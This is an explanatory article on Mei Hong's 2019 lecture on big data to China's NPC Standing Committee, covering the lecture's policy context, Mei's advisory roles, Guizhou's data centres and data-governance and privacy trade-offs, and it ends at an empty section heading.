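# Mei Hong's 2019 lecture on big data to China's National People's Congress Standing Committee

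## What was the lecture, and why was a computer scientist addressing the legislature?

On 26 October 2019, the computer scientist Mei Hong (梅宏) gave a lecture on big data to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the body that passes most of China's laws. Big data means data too large, fast or varied for ordinary tools to handle, and the methods for getting value from it. The lecture's title was "大数据：发展现状与未来趋势" ("Big data: current state and future trends"), and the NPC later issued the text. Mei was a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He had also been helping the Chinese government plan its big data research for several years.

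The lecture took place on a Saturday, after the Standing Committee finished a session that had begun on Monday. The committee's chairman, Li Zhanshu, closed the session in the Great Hall of the People with 168 members present. He then "presided over a lecture on the development of big data", according to *Top legislature wraps up bimonthly session* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua did not give the speaker's name or the lecture's title, which come from the NPC's own text, or report how many members stayed for the lecture.

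This was the fourteenth session of the 13th Standing Committee, as NPC Observer, a blog that tracks the legislature, confirms in *NPCSC Passes Cryptography Law, Grants State Supervision Commission Rulemaking Power* (2019). The lecture was probably also the fourteenth in that committee's lecture series, but neither NPC Observer nor Xinhua numbered it. The NPC most likely issued the text in the last days of October, but the exact day is uncertain.

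### What the committee does, and what a lecture does

The full NPC meets once a year, in March. Between those sessions, the Standing Committee meets about every two months and does most of the legislating.

The Standing Committee's work on 26 October shows what a binding act involves. The main item was a law on cryptography, the techniques that encrypt and authenticate information. Legislators had reviewed the draft twice, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on cryptography* (2019), and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee had argued that the country needed the law to regulate encryption and secure its networks. That afternoon the Standing Committee's leaders held a chairpersons' meeting and agreed which drafts would go to a vote (Xinhua, *Senior lawmakers meet before closing of top legislature bimonthly session*, 2019). The members then voted, and President Xi Jinping signed a decree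 releasing the law, which was to take effect on 1 January 2020 and carried heavy fines for violations.

The committee adopted three other decisions at the same meeting, all of which changed legal powers or requirements. One empowered the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, to issue its own regulations. Another suspended seven licensing provisions in China's 18 free trade zones for three years. The third gave Macau jurisdiction over part of a border crossing on the mainland.

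Mei's talk was a special lecture (专题讲座), which an invited expert gives to the committee's members. It involved no draft, vote or decree, and nobody was required to act on it, including the members. Although the NPC issued the text, the opinions in it remained Mei's. The economist Huang Yiping later lectured to the committee on the digital economy, meaning economic activity that depends on digital data, networks and information technology. His talk was also specialist advice that members were free to use or ignore.

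It is unclear how the committee picks its topics and speakers. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会 2019年度工作要点* (2019), its list of priorities for the year, opens with a general aim of improving legislation, oversight, the work of deputies, foreign exchanges and the committee's own development (自身建设). Lectures for members would fit best under the last of these, though this is an inference.

The practical need is easier to see, because few people could judge all the committee's bills unaided. To pass the cryptography law, members had to accept a distinction between "core", "ordinary" and "commercial" encryption, with different rules for each. An earlier government draft had required telecommunications companies and internet providers to help the police and security services decrypt information, but the final text dropped this requirement. NPC Observer expected the committee to put seven more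 bills out for public comment that week, on subjects including biosecurity, forests and marriage. The same committee passed a Data Security Law in June 2021.

### What "big data" meant

The term "big data" was popular well before people agreed on what it meant. In a September 2015 online interview on 中国政府网 (2015), the central government's website, Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at the State Information Center, a government institute, acknowledged that scholars, companies, officials and the public had no common understanding of it. He then went through the descriptions in use.

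One of them defines big data as any collection of data that existing technology cannot process within the time expected. By that definition, a collection stops being big data once tools can process it in time. Academics preferred a list of four English words beginning with V. Volume is the amount of data. Shan put the threshold at about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, but allowed that a few hundred terabytes sometimes count. Variety refers to data that does not fit into the rows and columns of a conventional database. Velocity is the speed of processing, which must be high enough to produce an answer while it is still useful. The fourth word is usually value, though some lists have veracity, meaning accuracy, instead.

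China's official definition also has four features: large volume, many types, fast access and high value in use. It comes from the State Council's *促进大数据发展行动纲要* (2015), an action outline of the central government's plans for the field. The State Council also described big data as becoming a new kind of information technology and service industry, one that collects, stores and cross-analyses data from scattered sources to find new knowledge. A judgement about "the state of big data" might therefore concern the data, the techniques or the industry, which need not be equally advanced.

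A phone map that colours a congested road red is an everyday example of big data. The map company estimates how fast cars are moving on each street by quickly combining the positions that a great many phones send continuously. A single phone's position is worth little on its own because it reveals almost nothing about traffic.

The other term, data governance, covers the laws, institutions, standards and technical means that determine who may hold, share and use data, and how they must protect it. Suppose a patient moves to a new hospital. Somebody has to decide whether its doctors may see the old hospital's scans, and for what purposes. The two hospitals need a common file format so that the new one can use the scans. They also need a way to prevent unauthorized access, and a rule about who is responsible if the files leak. Only a legislature can settle some of these matters, and better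 scanners or faster computers would not resolve any of them.

### How big data reached the top of the agenda

By 2019 big data had been a subject of national policy for five years. The term first appeared in the premier's annual government work report in March 2014. In October 2015 a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee formally proposed a national big data strategy, which included opening and sharing data resources. This history comes from *百个双语词汇93国家大数据战略* (2021), Xi'an International Studies University's bilingual glossary entry on the strategy.

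The State Council's outline came between the two, on 31 August 2015, and went to every provincial government and central ministry. (DigiChina's *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015) is an English translation.) The State Council called data a basic national strategic resource. It said China's advantages included the world's largest population of internet users, a rich supply of data and a large market for applications, and it noted breakthroughs in some key technologies.

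It also listed several problems. Government bodies shared too little data with one another and opened too little to the public. The industry's foundations were weak, and nobody had drawn up an overall design. Laws and regulations lagged behind, and innovative uses were confined to too few areas. The problems with sharing and law both concern data governance, and law is the legislature's responsibility. The government had named missing laws as an obstacle to big data four years before Mei spoke, which is probably a good reason for legislators to want a briefing.

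In December 2017, before the legislature heard its lecture, the Politburo, the group of senior leaders at the head of the Party, held a study session on the national big data strategy. At these sessions the leaders usually listen to an expert, and then the general secretary speaks. *深入认识大数据发展的五个问题* (2019), an article in the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, opens with Xi Jinping's remarks from that day. Xi told his colleagues to understand deeply the current state and trends of big data and its effects on the economy and society, and to analyse China's achievements and problems in the field. He also called for better digital infrastructure, for integrating and opening up data resources, and for keeping data secure.

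Mei was very probably the scholar who briefed the Politburo on that occasion, although the remarks that Study Times quotes do not mention the speaker. If so, the Standing Committee was inviting someone the Party's leaders had already heard on the same subject. The title of his 2019 lecture, with its "current state" and "future trends", is close to Xi's phrase. That is weak evidence of a direct link, since any survey lecture might have such a title, but the lecture did match an assignment Xi had given officials two years earlier.

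The Study Times article appeared on 18 October 2019, eight days before the lecture, and is less enthusiastic than one might expect from the policy documents. After quoting Xi, it warns that big data is not all-powerful, that it has drawbacks, and that people should avoid "blind worship of data". Such doubts were evidently acceptable in the Party's own press at the time.

### Mei Hong and his stake in the subject

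Mei became known for his work in software engineering, the study of how to build large programs reliably. He specialised in component-based software, which developers assemble from reusable parts, and in the middleware that lets those parts work together. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, elected him a fellow for this work.

Mei grew up in Guizhou, in south-western China. He received his doctorate from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1992 and then moved to Peking University, where he became dean of the school of electronics engineering and computer science. He later held senior posts at universities in Shanghai and Beijing. According to his Peking University work record, he left his post as executive vice-president of the Beijing Institute of Technology in June 2019 and returned to Peking University as a professor the same month. During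 2019 he also became a vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's research institution, so he may have held both the professorship and the military post when he gave the lecture.

Mei had explained big data to wider audiences before. His talk at a popular science event in the mid-2010s, *信息化 3.0 与大数据* ("Informatization 3.0 and big data"), placed it within a history of informatization (信息化), the Chinese policy term for the spread of information technology through the economy and government. He divided that history into stages. In the first, digitization, people used stand-alone computers. In the second, networking, the computers were connected. In the third, which he said was beginning, the gains would come from mining data deeply and combining it across sources. The talk can't establish what he later told the legislators, but it shows that he was thinking about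 big data as a phase in a country's development as well as a set of techniques.

His government roles do more to explain the invitation. Peking University lists more than twenty years of them, beginning in 1998 with the supervision of software projects under the 863 programme, the state's long-running plan for high technology. From 2012 to 2015 he was chief scientist of that programme's expert committee on computing, and over the same years he shared the leadership of the experts advising a state project called "Chinese Cloud". In 2014 he became chief scientist of the national working group on big data standards. Groups like this agree on the common terms and formats without which one organisation's data is of little use to another. From 2015 he was also chief scientist of the expert committee for cloud computing and big data in the National Key Research and Development Program, a main channel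 of state research funding. (Cloud computing is the supply of computing power and storage over a network.)

Mei helped write the plans as well as oversee them. According to the University of Macau's *講者簡介 Speaker Profile*, he headed the group that drafted the implementation plan for the state's cloud computing and big data programme. He also led the drafting of the proposal and implementation plan for a big data project under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a set of long-range national projects. The profile lists his post at the Beijing Institute of Technology as current, so this drafting came before the lecture.

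The legislators were therefore hearing an assessment of big data from a man who had helped design the state's programmes for it. Peking University records that in 2019 he also held two positions outside government, as director of the China Computer Federation's big data task force and as one of ten members of the academic advisory board of DAMO Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Alibaba, like any large internet company, has an interest in what the law lets it do with data.

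Mei's connections to the state's plans were public, and few Chinese experts of comparable standing would have had none. They still affect how far readers can rely on his judgements. If he told the committee that Chinese big data was weak in some respect, he was to some extent describing the results of programmes he had helped to run. Such an admission would have been awkward for him, which makes it more credible. Any call he made for more research funding or more work on standards needs closer scrutiny, because groups he led were among those likely to receive the money and do the work.

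## How far did Mei Hong think big data had come?

In his earlier popular science talk, Mei called big data an important hallmark of the third stage of informatization, which he thought was just beginning. On this view, the most valuable uses of data were still to come.

The account below relies on what Mei said on other occasions and on what other specialists and officials wrote about the same questions. It does not draw on the text that the NPC issued, which is the authoritative source for his words, examples and figures in October 2019.

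### The three stages of informatization

Mei called his three stages informatization 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. A chain of shops (not his example) illustrates the differences. In the first stage, digitization, each shop records its own sales on a stand-alone computer, and the manager prints a monthly summary. In the second, networking, the shops' computers are connected to head office, which can see what every shop has in stock. In the third, which Mei called 智慧化, the intelligent use of data, head office combines the sales with weather forecasts and delivery records to estimate how many umbrellas each shop will need next week.

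Each stage depends on the one before it. Head office can't combine records that exist only on paper or sit on forty unconnected machines. If Mei's scheme is right, the value of big data comes more from combining records collected for other purposes than from owning a lot of data.

In *大数据研究*, Li Guojie and Cheng Xueqi (2012) had earlier given a similar account of where the data came from, attributing its explosion to the merging of people, machines and physical objects into one connected world. Science contributed some of it. For example, images of the connections in a single cubic millimetre of brain take up more than a petabyte. But they thought the recent surge came mainly from daily life, especially from the services of internet companies. A search company keeps logs to run its search engine, and using them to track an epidemic is a separate task that requires different methods and can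 go wrong in different ways.

Mei also tried to explain "Internet Plus", a state strategy for bringing the internet into older industries. He looked at it as infrastructure, a way of thinking and a guide to implementation. He argued that it mattered greatly in the 3.0 era, so his history of computing was partly a case for current policy.

The scheme is a rough measure of progress because it has no test for when a stage is complete. One ministry can be forecasting demand from live data while another still retypes paper forms.

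### Describing, predicting and advising

A finer way to measure progress is by what people do with their data. They use descriptive analysis to establish what happened, predictive analysis to estimate what will probably happen, and prescriptive analysis to work out what to do about it.

FINDIT (2016), a Taiwanese business site, explained the differences between the levels with elections. Anyone with a calculator can add up the parties' past vote shares, but forecasting the next result from them is much harder. FINDIT put another level, diagnosis, between the two, where people interpret the figures and may disagree. Prediction is also hard for the video company Netflix, because the same customer may want one thing on a Monday and another at the weekend, and the company can't tell which from totals of past viewing. Advice is harder still, because even if a forecaster gives one outcome a 70%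 chance and another 20%, the best choice depends on what each option would gain, lose and risk.

Road traffic shows why the difficulty rises. Huanqiu's *数据流入高速路,物流交通有了新玩法* (2019) describes a system on the roughly 100-kilometre expressway between Suzhou, Jiaxing and Hangzhou, in the Yangtze delta. The system uses records going back to 2004.

At the descriptive level, the operator counts cars. It found, for example, that traffic between the road's 11 expressway interchanges made up more than 46% of the total. A faulty sensor could spoil such a count, but a second sensor would expose the error.

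When a car enters at Suzhou at 9:45 am, the system predicts that it will leave at Shengze about 30 minutes later. The prediction depends on drivers behaving much as they did before, which they may not do on a public holiday or after an accident. But it is easy to check half an hour later by seeing whether the car has left at Shengze.

If traffic builds up, the system moves on to prescription. It works out where the cars in the crowded section are coming from, forecasts congestion on the rest of this car's route and generates a plan. It publishes travel times and detours, and uses lane signals to direct the car off at the nearest interchange. Wang Dongping, a vice-president of the engineering group 苏交科, told Huanqiu that earlier research had only tried to control congestion that had already started.

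As an invented example, suppose the expressway takes 30 minutes when clear and 70 in a jam, while the detour always takes 45. If the probability of a jam is *p*, staying on the expressway takes an average of 30 + 40*p* minutes. This equals 45 when *p* is 0.375, so the system should recommend the detour whenever a jam is more than 37.5% likely. If a jam is 70% likely, staying would take 58 minutes on average.

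However, the advice changes the traffic. If the system sends a thousand drivers onto the detour, the detour no longer takes 45 minutes, and the jam may never form. A good plan has to allow for its own effects, which may not appear in past records. The plan is also hard to check afterwards, because nobody can observe how long a diverted car would have taken on its original route. Somebody also has to decide whether faster trips for motorists are worth more lorries in the towns along the detour, which is not a question about data.

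FINDIT held that analysis is more valuable when people are less involved in it. This makes sense for recommending films, where a bad suggestion does almost no harm, but it is less convincing for a road. Huanqiu's description relies heavily on Wang, so it is better evidence of what the system was meant to do than of how well it worked. Still, it shows that Chinese engineers were attempting all three kinds of analysis on a real road by 2019.

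### Why more data is harder to use

The amount of data was growing very quickly. *大数据及其应用方兴未艾* (2019), the preface to a journal's special issue on big data, cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that the world would have 175 zettabytes by 2025. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The preface concludes from the forecast that recent years had produced more than 99% of all the data in human history, but a forecast for one year can't establish that.

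Storage is the first thing to fall short. A disk that reads 200 megabytes a second needs about 58 days to read one petabyte. If the same data is spread over 1,000 disks working simultaneously, reading it takes less than an hour and a half. But more disks mean more breakdowns. If one disk in fifty fails each year, the owner can expect about 20 failures a year among the 1,000, and some faults will corrupt data without anyone noticing. In one article in the special issue, researchers from the company Sangfor and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology addressed this problem by proposing a way to check data from end to end in GlusterFS, a system that spreads files over many machines.

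The calculations also have to be split among machines. MapReduce, a Google method mentioned in the preface, gives each machine a portion of the data and then combines the partial results. This works well for counting cars, since a hundred machines can each count the cars in their own records and one more can add up the totals. It is less suitable for forecasting traffic, because a queue at one junction depends on what is happening at the others, so the machines must keep exchanging results and waiting for one another.

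The work in some tasks also grows faster than the data. Comparing every pair among a million records takes about 500 billion comparisons. A thousand times as many records, or a billion, would take about a million times as many comparisons. Buying a thousand times more computers would not be enough, so researchers need methods that avoid most of the comparisons and still give a reliable answer.

The remaining area is theory, where faster machines help least. If a city recorded 1,000 different quantities, from bus fares to rainfall, it would have 499,500 pairs to compare. Even if none of the quantities were really connected, a conventional statistical test with a 5% error rate would report a link in about 25,000 of those pairs. Recording the same quantities for longer makes real patterns easier to confirm, but adding new quantities creates more false leads. Engineers need to know how much data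 is enough, when a sample would do as well, and which patterns would hold if somebody acted on them. More data helps least with the last question, which matters most for prescriptive analysis.

### China's strengths and weaknesses

Official assessments in the months before the lecture were optimistic. In May 2019 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), in *中国大数据与实体经济融合发展白皮书* (2019), found that the industry was developing well and that big data was spreading into every part of the real economy. Miao Wei, the minister of industry and information technology, spoke of significant progress the same month, according to China Daily's *Expert opinion voiced at big data expo* (2019). He pointed to big data platforms in manufacturing, commerce, finance, transport and medical care, and promised a national industrial data centre. CAICT is a research institute under Miao's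 ministry, so the two assessments are not fully independent. A list of platforms also gives little indication of how many people use them, or for which kind of analysis.

Between 2011 and 2019 China's digital economy grew from 9.5 trillion to 35.8 trillion yuan, and from 20.3% to 36.2% of GDP. Zhao Chenxi (2021) reported these CAICT figures in the newspaper Legal Daily, in *专家称大数据发展建立在牺牲个人信息保护基础上系误区*. They imply that, before adjusting for inflation, the digital economy grew about 18% a year and the whole economy roughly 10%. Mei spoke with two months of 2019 left, so any full-year figure available to him would have been for 2018 or earlier.

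A share above a third of GDP is possible only with a broad definition. A narrow definition covers the businesses that make and sell digital technology, such as electronics, telecommunications and software companies. A broad one adds the output that other industries owe to that technology. Suppose a steelworks buys sensors and software and gets more steel from the same furnaces. Both counts include the sensors and software, but the broad count also includes some of the steel, and a statistician has to estimate how much. Two careful researchers could therefore publish very different totals for the same country and year. Neither total would measure big data, because both include much activity that involves no large-scale analysis.

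China was weaker in the technology underneath the applications. The preface to the 2019 special issue lists three typical big data technologies: MapReduce from Google, Hive from Facebook and Spark from the University of California, Berkeley. Hive and Spark are open source, so Chinese engineers could use them freely and depended more on foreign design than on foreign suppliers. That dependence still suggests that China was better at applying these tools than at inventing them.

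This worry continued after the lecture. *大数据分析处理技术新体系的思考* (Cheng Xueqi, Liu Shenghua and Zhang Ruqing, 2022), which proposed a new generation of systems for analysing big data, appeared in a journal feature on building a self-reliant Chinese information technology system. In October 2026, Guizhou was counting on two new provincial laboratories to help solve "chokepoint" problems (卡脖子), the usual Chinese term for technologies that foreign suppliers could withhold.

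The article on big data in Study Times also called for government, companies and universities to fund frontier research and train more specialists. The State Council had already complained in 2015 that government data was closed.

### Mei's doubts about Guizhou

The abstract of Mei's earlier talk contains no warning about hype, blind construction or imitation. His best-documented doubts concern his home province, Guizhou. According to Science and Technology Daily's *擦亮大数据“金字招牌”* (2026), Mei has admitted he was sceptical at first about the province's plans to develop big data. The newspaper does not give his reasons or say when he changed his mind. It mentions him soon after quoting Xi Jinping, who said the plans made sense when he visited Guizhou's big data exhibition centre in June 2015. Mei's doubts make Xi's verdict look more far-sighted, which may be why the newspaper included them.

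Others have explained why Guizhou suited big data. The provincial news service 天眼新闻 recalled in *聚焦2026数博会｜东数西算，贵州算明白了三件事* (2026) that many people had questioned why a mountainous, remote province that was not rich should get involved. Cooling was a large part of the answer. Servers give off heat, and removing it can account for a large part of a data centre's running costs. Guizhou's average temperature is about 15°C, its electricity is cheaper than in the east, and it lies away from earthquake zones. Huawei's cloud business put the cost of computing there at about 30% below that on the coast. Tencent built a data centre inside a mountain that uses only about 10% more electricity than the computers themselves need.

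Companies did come to Guizhou, despite doubts that they would. By 2026 the province had 50 major data centres in operation or under construction, and its tenants included Apple, Huawei and Tencent. The doubt about whether Guizhou would do much with the data was better founded. 天眼新闻 acknowledges that storage alone had limited value. Early in the five-year plan that began in 2021, Guizhou's total computing capacity was 0.84 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). It has since grown more than two hundredfold. So when Mei gave his lecture, the province was probably much better at storing data than at computing with it.

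By August 2026, Mei was chairing Guizhou's new expert advisory committee on data. He called the province's results heartening, according to Guizhou Radio and Television's report *贵州数据专家咨询委员会咨询会议召开* (2026), but because of his role, his praise carries less weight than an outsider's would.

In the Study Times article, Wang Lu objected instead to people who believe whatever the data seems to show. Wang also worried about false data, leaks, anxiety and people losing the habit of dealing with one another except through numbers. A reprint is dated 18 October 2019, but the original's web address contains the date 6 September, so the article probably came out about seven weeks before the lecture. Wang's phrase "blind worship of data" ends a passage that recommends more data centres, more research and better public education, and Wang saw no conflict between the objection and building faster. A sceptic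 about Guizhou could trust the analysis but have doubts about the data centres.

### What has happened since 2019

Mei's view that the intelligent use of data was at an early stage has held up well for the rules and markets for passing data between organisations, but less well for the tools, which matured quickly. In its *大数据白皮书* (2021), published that December, CAICT judged that China had a complete set of tools for putting data to economic use, but described the basic rules and market arrangements for passing data between organisations as still at a starting, exploratory stage. CAICT had been upbeat in 2019 and had good reason to report success again, which makes its admission about the rules more believable.

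Cheng and colleagues reached a similar view from the engineering side. They found that big data systems had become markedly faster and more efficient, but that harder problems had emerged. Organisations had too much data but too little that was valuable. Analysis remained complex and uncertain, and it was difficult to let data circulate while keeping its use secure and trustworthy. More computing power would not solve any of these problems, two of which concern the quality and movement of data more than its volume.

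Guizhou's later record fits this pattern. Its computing capacity reached 179 exaflops in 2026, and in August 98.34% of it was for artificial intelligence, according to Guizhou Radio and Television's *数据要素价值释放的“中国路径”* (2026). The same report describes systems that monitor coal mines and raise the alarm 5 to 10 seconds sooner, and another that reviews public tenders and similar transactions ten times as efficiently as people do. These figures come from a provincial broadcaster on the opening day of the province's own expo, and the capacity figure doesn't show how much was used. Even so, Guizhou had under one exaflop a few years earlier and could not have run AI on this scale then.

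Trade in data has moved more slowly. China's first data exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015, and by March 2026 it listed 1,623 products from 866 data businesses, an average of fewer than two each. One recent sale shows how much work it can take to make collected data usable. Monitoring stations on China's rivers and dams had long recorded water levels, rainfall and the movement of dam walls, but most of the readings sat unused on servers. Guizhou's state water investment company cleaned its readings, removed sensitive details, put them into a common structure and offered them to hydropower companies for planning generation and anticipating disasters. Science and Technology Daily reported a price of 30.8 million yuan and called the deal China's first sale of water-monitoring data.

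## What did he say about privacy, governance and risk, and what did he recommend?

Privacy makes records about people harder to pass on than water readings, which are fairly easy to sell. Much of the value of big data in medicine, finance and public services depends on these personal records.

The account below relies on Mei's other talks, the law in force at the time, and Chinese officials and specialists who were working on the same problem. Like the account of his view of the technology, it does not draw on the NPC's text, so it gives neither his wording nor his list of recommendations.

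### Why governance could hold big data back

In Mei's scheme of informatization, the largest gains come from combining data across sources. But combining it also exposes the people and organisations the data describes. A hospital's records could reveal a patient's HIV infection to her employer, the hospital's costs to a competitor, and an outbreak at an army base to a foreign government. Removing the names gives only limited protection, because a record detailed enough to match with others is often detailed enough to identify somebody.

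Big data therefore needs rules and techniques that let people combine records while limiting exposure. Mei concluded that China did not have enough of either. The State Council had already acknowledged the shortage of rules in 2015, when it complained that government data was closed and laws were lagging.

Mei had already discussed the subject with the Party's leaders. *China-Xi Jinping Outlines Big Data Strategy at Politburo Meeting*, a summary by the Indian research group CCAS, names him as the expert who gave the Politburo an explanation and suggestions on 8 December 2017. Xi asked at that session for data to be both shared and secure, without settling which aim should give way when the two conflict.

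### What data governance includes

In its narrow sense, data governance covers the actions a single organisation takes about its data and, above all, who makes the decisions and who is responsible for them. Wang Yukai, a professor at the Central Party School, starts with this definition in *数据治理的内涵、困境及其实践路径* (2023), then widens it to include ownership, rights of use, security, standards, and technical work from collection to storage. In July 2020, the accounting firm KPMG China was still presenting the extension of data governance from companies to society as a new idea in *数据大治理*.

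A hospital scan raises most of these issues. Its legal status is unclear because the image shows the patient's body, but the hospital paid for the machine and a doctor wrote the diagnosis. Ownership is also hard to apply to something that people can copy without taking it from anyone. It may be more useful to specify who can do what with the scan than to name a single owner.

Somebody also has to decide whether to publish any figures from the scans. Security and privacy need separate attention, because good security keeps out hackers but doesn't stop a clerk with a valid password from looking up a neighbour.

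Wang sorts the work into three levels. The top level covers principles, strategy and the division of duties; the middle covers rules, rights and information systems; and the bottom covers procedures and tools for particular problems. The work can also be divided by who decides. The state can legislate on whether research needs a patient's consent, the medical profession can agree on codes for diagnoses, and each hospital can control its own passwords. A failure at any level can stop the whole effort. Even if the law permits research, it will achieve little if two hospitals record liver failure differently, or if they use common codes but no hospital's lawyer will approve the data transfer.

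### What secrecy and sharing cost a hospital

Data mining in medicine was producing commercial value by July 2018, according to the *Big Data Security White Paper 2018* (2018), New America's translation of a CAICT paper. An invented example shows what hospitals would gain and lose by pooling their records for research.

Suppose a common drug raises a patient's yearly risk of liver failure from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A hospital with 2,000 patients on the drug would expect 0.6 cases a year, compared with 0.2 if the drug were harmless. More than half of such hospitals would see no cases in a given year, so their own records would give them no reason to suspect the drug. If 100 hospitals of this size pooled their records, they would have 200,000 patients and expect 60 cases instead of 20. Chance typically changes a count of 20 by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so it would not plausibly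 explain an excess of 40.

If every hospital keeps its records secret, no outsider learns anything about a patient, but about 40 people a year suffer liver failure from a drug their doctors think is safe. Nobody can tell which patients those are, so this harm is easier to overlook than the harm from a leak, whose victims can complain.

The opposite policy is to publish everything except the names. Researchers would soon find the side effect, but many patients would be easy to identify. For example, a district of 100,000 people might publish records that show sex and date of birth. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, which makes 58,400 combinations with sex. If birthdays fall evenly, about 18% of residents are the only person with their combination. Anyone who knows such a resident's sex and date of birth could find their record and read the rest of it. If the records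 also show the date of each hospital visit, knowing one of those dates as well would be enough to identify almost anybody.

Publishing only the year of birth would leave about 625 people in each combination. This would be much safer, but it would make the data useless to a researcher who studies newborns and needs their ages in days.

A compromise is to keep the records at each hospital. Each hospital counts its patients on the drug and the cases of liver failure among them, and sends only the two totals to the researchers. The hospitals have to pay for common codes and software. They will also miss cases where a patient gets the drug at one hospital and develops liver failure at another, unless somebody links the records.

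Even totals can reveal one patient's diagnosis. Someone could ask how many patients have HIV, then how many have it and were not born on 3 May 1961, and subtract one answer from the other. Hospitals can make this harder by adding a small random error to every answer. If each hospital's errors have a standard deviation of one patient, the errors in the total for 100 hospitals have a standard deviation of 10. The 40 extra cases would still stand out, at between three and four standard deviations above the normal count, compared with about nine without the added errors. If the drug caused only 20 extra cases, though, researchers would spot them in the exact figures but could easily miss them once the errors were added.

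Mei has since supported a related approach, trusted data spaces, in which organisations exchange or use one another's data under common rules that software helps to enforce. At an energy data event in Guiyang in August 2025, he called them the vehicle and enabler of data governance, according to Economic Daily's *Trusted Data Spaces Are the Vehicle and Enabler of Data Governance* (2025). He gave that talk nearly six years after the lecture, so it is weak evidence of what he told the legislators.

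### The law in October 2019

China's main law in this area was the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. Network operators had to collect personal information lawfully and only where necessary, explain why they were collecting it, and obtain consent. They also needed consent to share it, unless they had processed it so that nobody could identify the person or restore the original. Offenders could face fines of up to ten times their illegal gains, or up to one million yuan if they had none.

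A hospital's lawyer would have found it hard to rely on the exception for processed data. Records in which 18% of people can still be identified by birthday and sex probably do not qualify, and the law contained no test of how much processing was enough. It also had no separate exception for medical research. The hospital would be blamed for a leak, while most of the benefit of sharing would go to patients elsewhere. A cautious lawyer would have advised against sharing, even where the research was worth doing.

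The law dealt mainly with network security. Hong Yanqing's slides *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (2023) quote its definition of cybersecurity as preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents, keeping networks reliable, and preserving the integrity, confidentiality and availability of their data. A hospital could meet that standard even if no researcher ever used its records. The Data Security Law of 2021, by contrast, defines data security as effective protection together with lawful use.

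Legislators had also left data ownership unresolved. The General Provisions of the Civil Law, in force since October 2017, protected personal information but for data in general only deferred to any provisions in other laws. The first draft of a comprehensive data law did not appear until July 2020, when experts were still drafting a law on personal information, according to Mizuho Bank (China) (2020), in *中国、デジタル経済促進に向けた情報管理関連の法整備を推進*.

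In early 2021, two deputies in Guangdong's provincial congress complained about the effects of these gaps. Zhou Jixiong, who ran China Mobile's Dongguan branch, told Zhao that the law did not settle which organisations were qualified to obtain data or where businesses could lawfully collect it. Han Jun, a leader of Shenzhen's lawyers' association, described the digital economy as growing wild. He listed indiscriminate collection, improper use, unlawful disclosure and theft of personal data, and said that unclear rights were causing constant legal disputes between companies. Both wanted legislation, though Zhou's company would presumably have benefited from clear permission to use the data it held.

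The European Union had gone further with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It gives health data special protection but lets lawmakers permit its use in research if there are safeguards, an option the Chinese hospital did not have.

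Two years after the GDPR began to apply, KPMG China called it the strictest law on personal information. KPMG credited it with better protection and greater public awareness of data rights, but also cited research that it had raised companies' compliance costs and might hold back innovative start-ups. When Mei gave his lecture, the regulation had applied for 17 months, too short a time to judge its effect on new companies.

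### Mei's advice in Macau

Mei gave similar advice in a talk on big data and the digital economy at the University of Macau, to an audience that included civil servants on a leadership course. The university's notice gives the date as 16 November but omits the year. The talk probably came after the 2019 lecture, because the notice lists Mei as president of the China Computer Federation, and in 2019 he was still director of its big data task force.

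According to a University of Macau notice, he closed by discussing governance systems, the digital economy, independent technology, data sharing and openness, and coordinated data centres, in that order. The notice lists only these headings, so it shows which problems he thought important but gives almost no detail about his solutions.

The first heading, "big data-based governance systems" in the university's wording, could mean rules for handling data or the use of data to run a government. For example, a city might limit who may see residents' travel records, or it might use those records to decide where to send inspectors. Using data to govern makes rules for handling it more necessary, and a speaker who recommends "big data governance" may mean either.

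The digital economy heading addresses the State Council's complaint that innovative uses of data were confined to too few areas, but it is the least specific of the five. Anyone recommending wider use of big data would need to name the industries and explain why companies in them were not already using it. For example, a factory that has never recorded its breakdowns needs sensors first, while a bank with twenty years of records may need permission to combine them.

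Independent technology was already a national aim. At the 2017 Politburo session, Xi asked for breakthroughs in core big data technology and an "independent and controllable" industrial chain, according to CGTN's *Xi says China must accelerate execution of big data strategy*. Open-source software such as Hive and Spark reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but by the time of the lecture its limits were clear. After the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, Huawei could still put the open-source version of Google's Android on its new phones, but not Google's own apps. To be independent, Chinese engineers would need the freedom to copy the shared code and the ability to maintain and improve it.

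The State Council had also identified the problem with data sharing and openness in 2015. Sharing data between agencies and opening it to the public need different rules. A tax office and a business registry can share a company's accounts without releasing them to anyone else, while a city can publish its bus timetable with almost no risk. An official who hears only that the government should be "more open" cannot know which records to publish.

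Sharing data across borders is harder still. A study of a rare disease might need patients from ten countries, but the Cybersecurity Law required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Yang, Ma and Lu (2019) reported in *Xi envisions cooperation on big data development* that Xi sent a letter to Guizhou's big data expo in May 2019, urging countries to cooperate on the legal, security and governance challenges of big data. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yuanzhi (2020) found in *全球数据治理* that governments disagreed about who owns data and how it should move across borders. They recommended pursuing data sovereignty, data protection and economic growth together, but an official deciding whether to let the study's records leave China would still have to choose between these aims.

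The last heading, coordinated data centres, is probably meant to address the risk that provinces build computing capacity separately and without regard to demand. A coordinated system could place less urgent work, such as storing old records, where power is cheap and keep urgent work close to users. A central government could turn this subject into a building plan more easily than the other four.

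These headings closely match what Xi had asked for at the 2017 session. Mei had been advising the government for years by then, so the influence could have run in either direction. The Macau talk therefore can't show which priorities were originally his.

### Must protection and use conflict?

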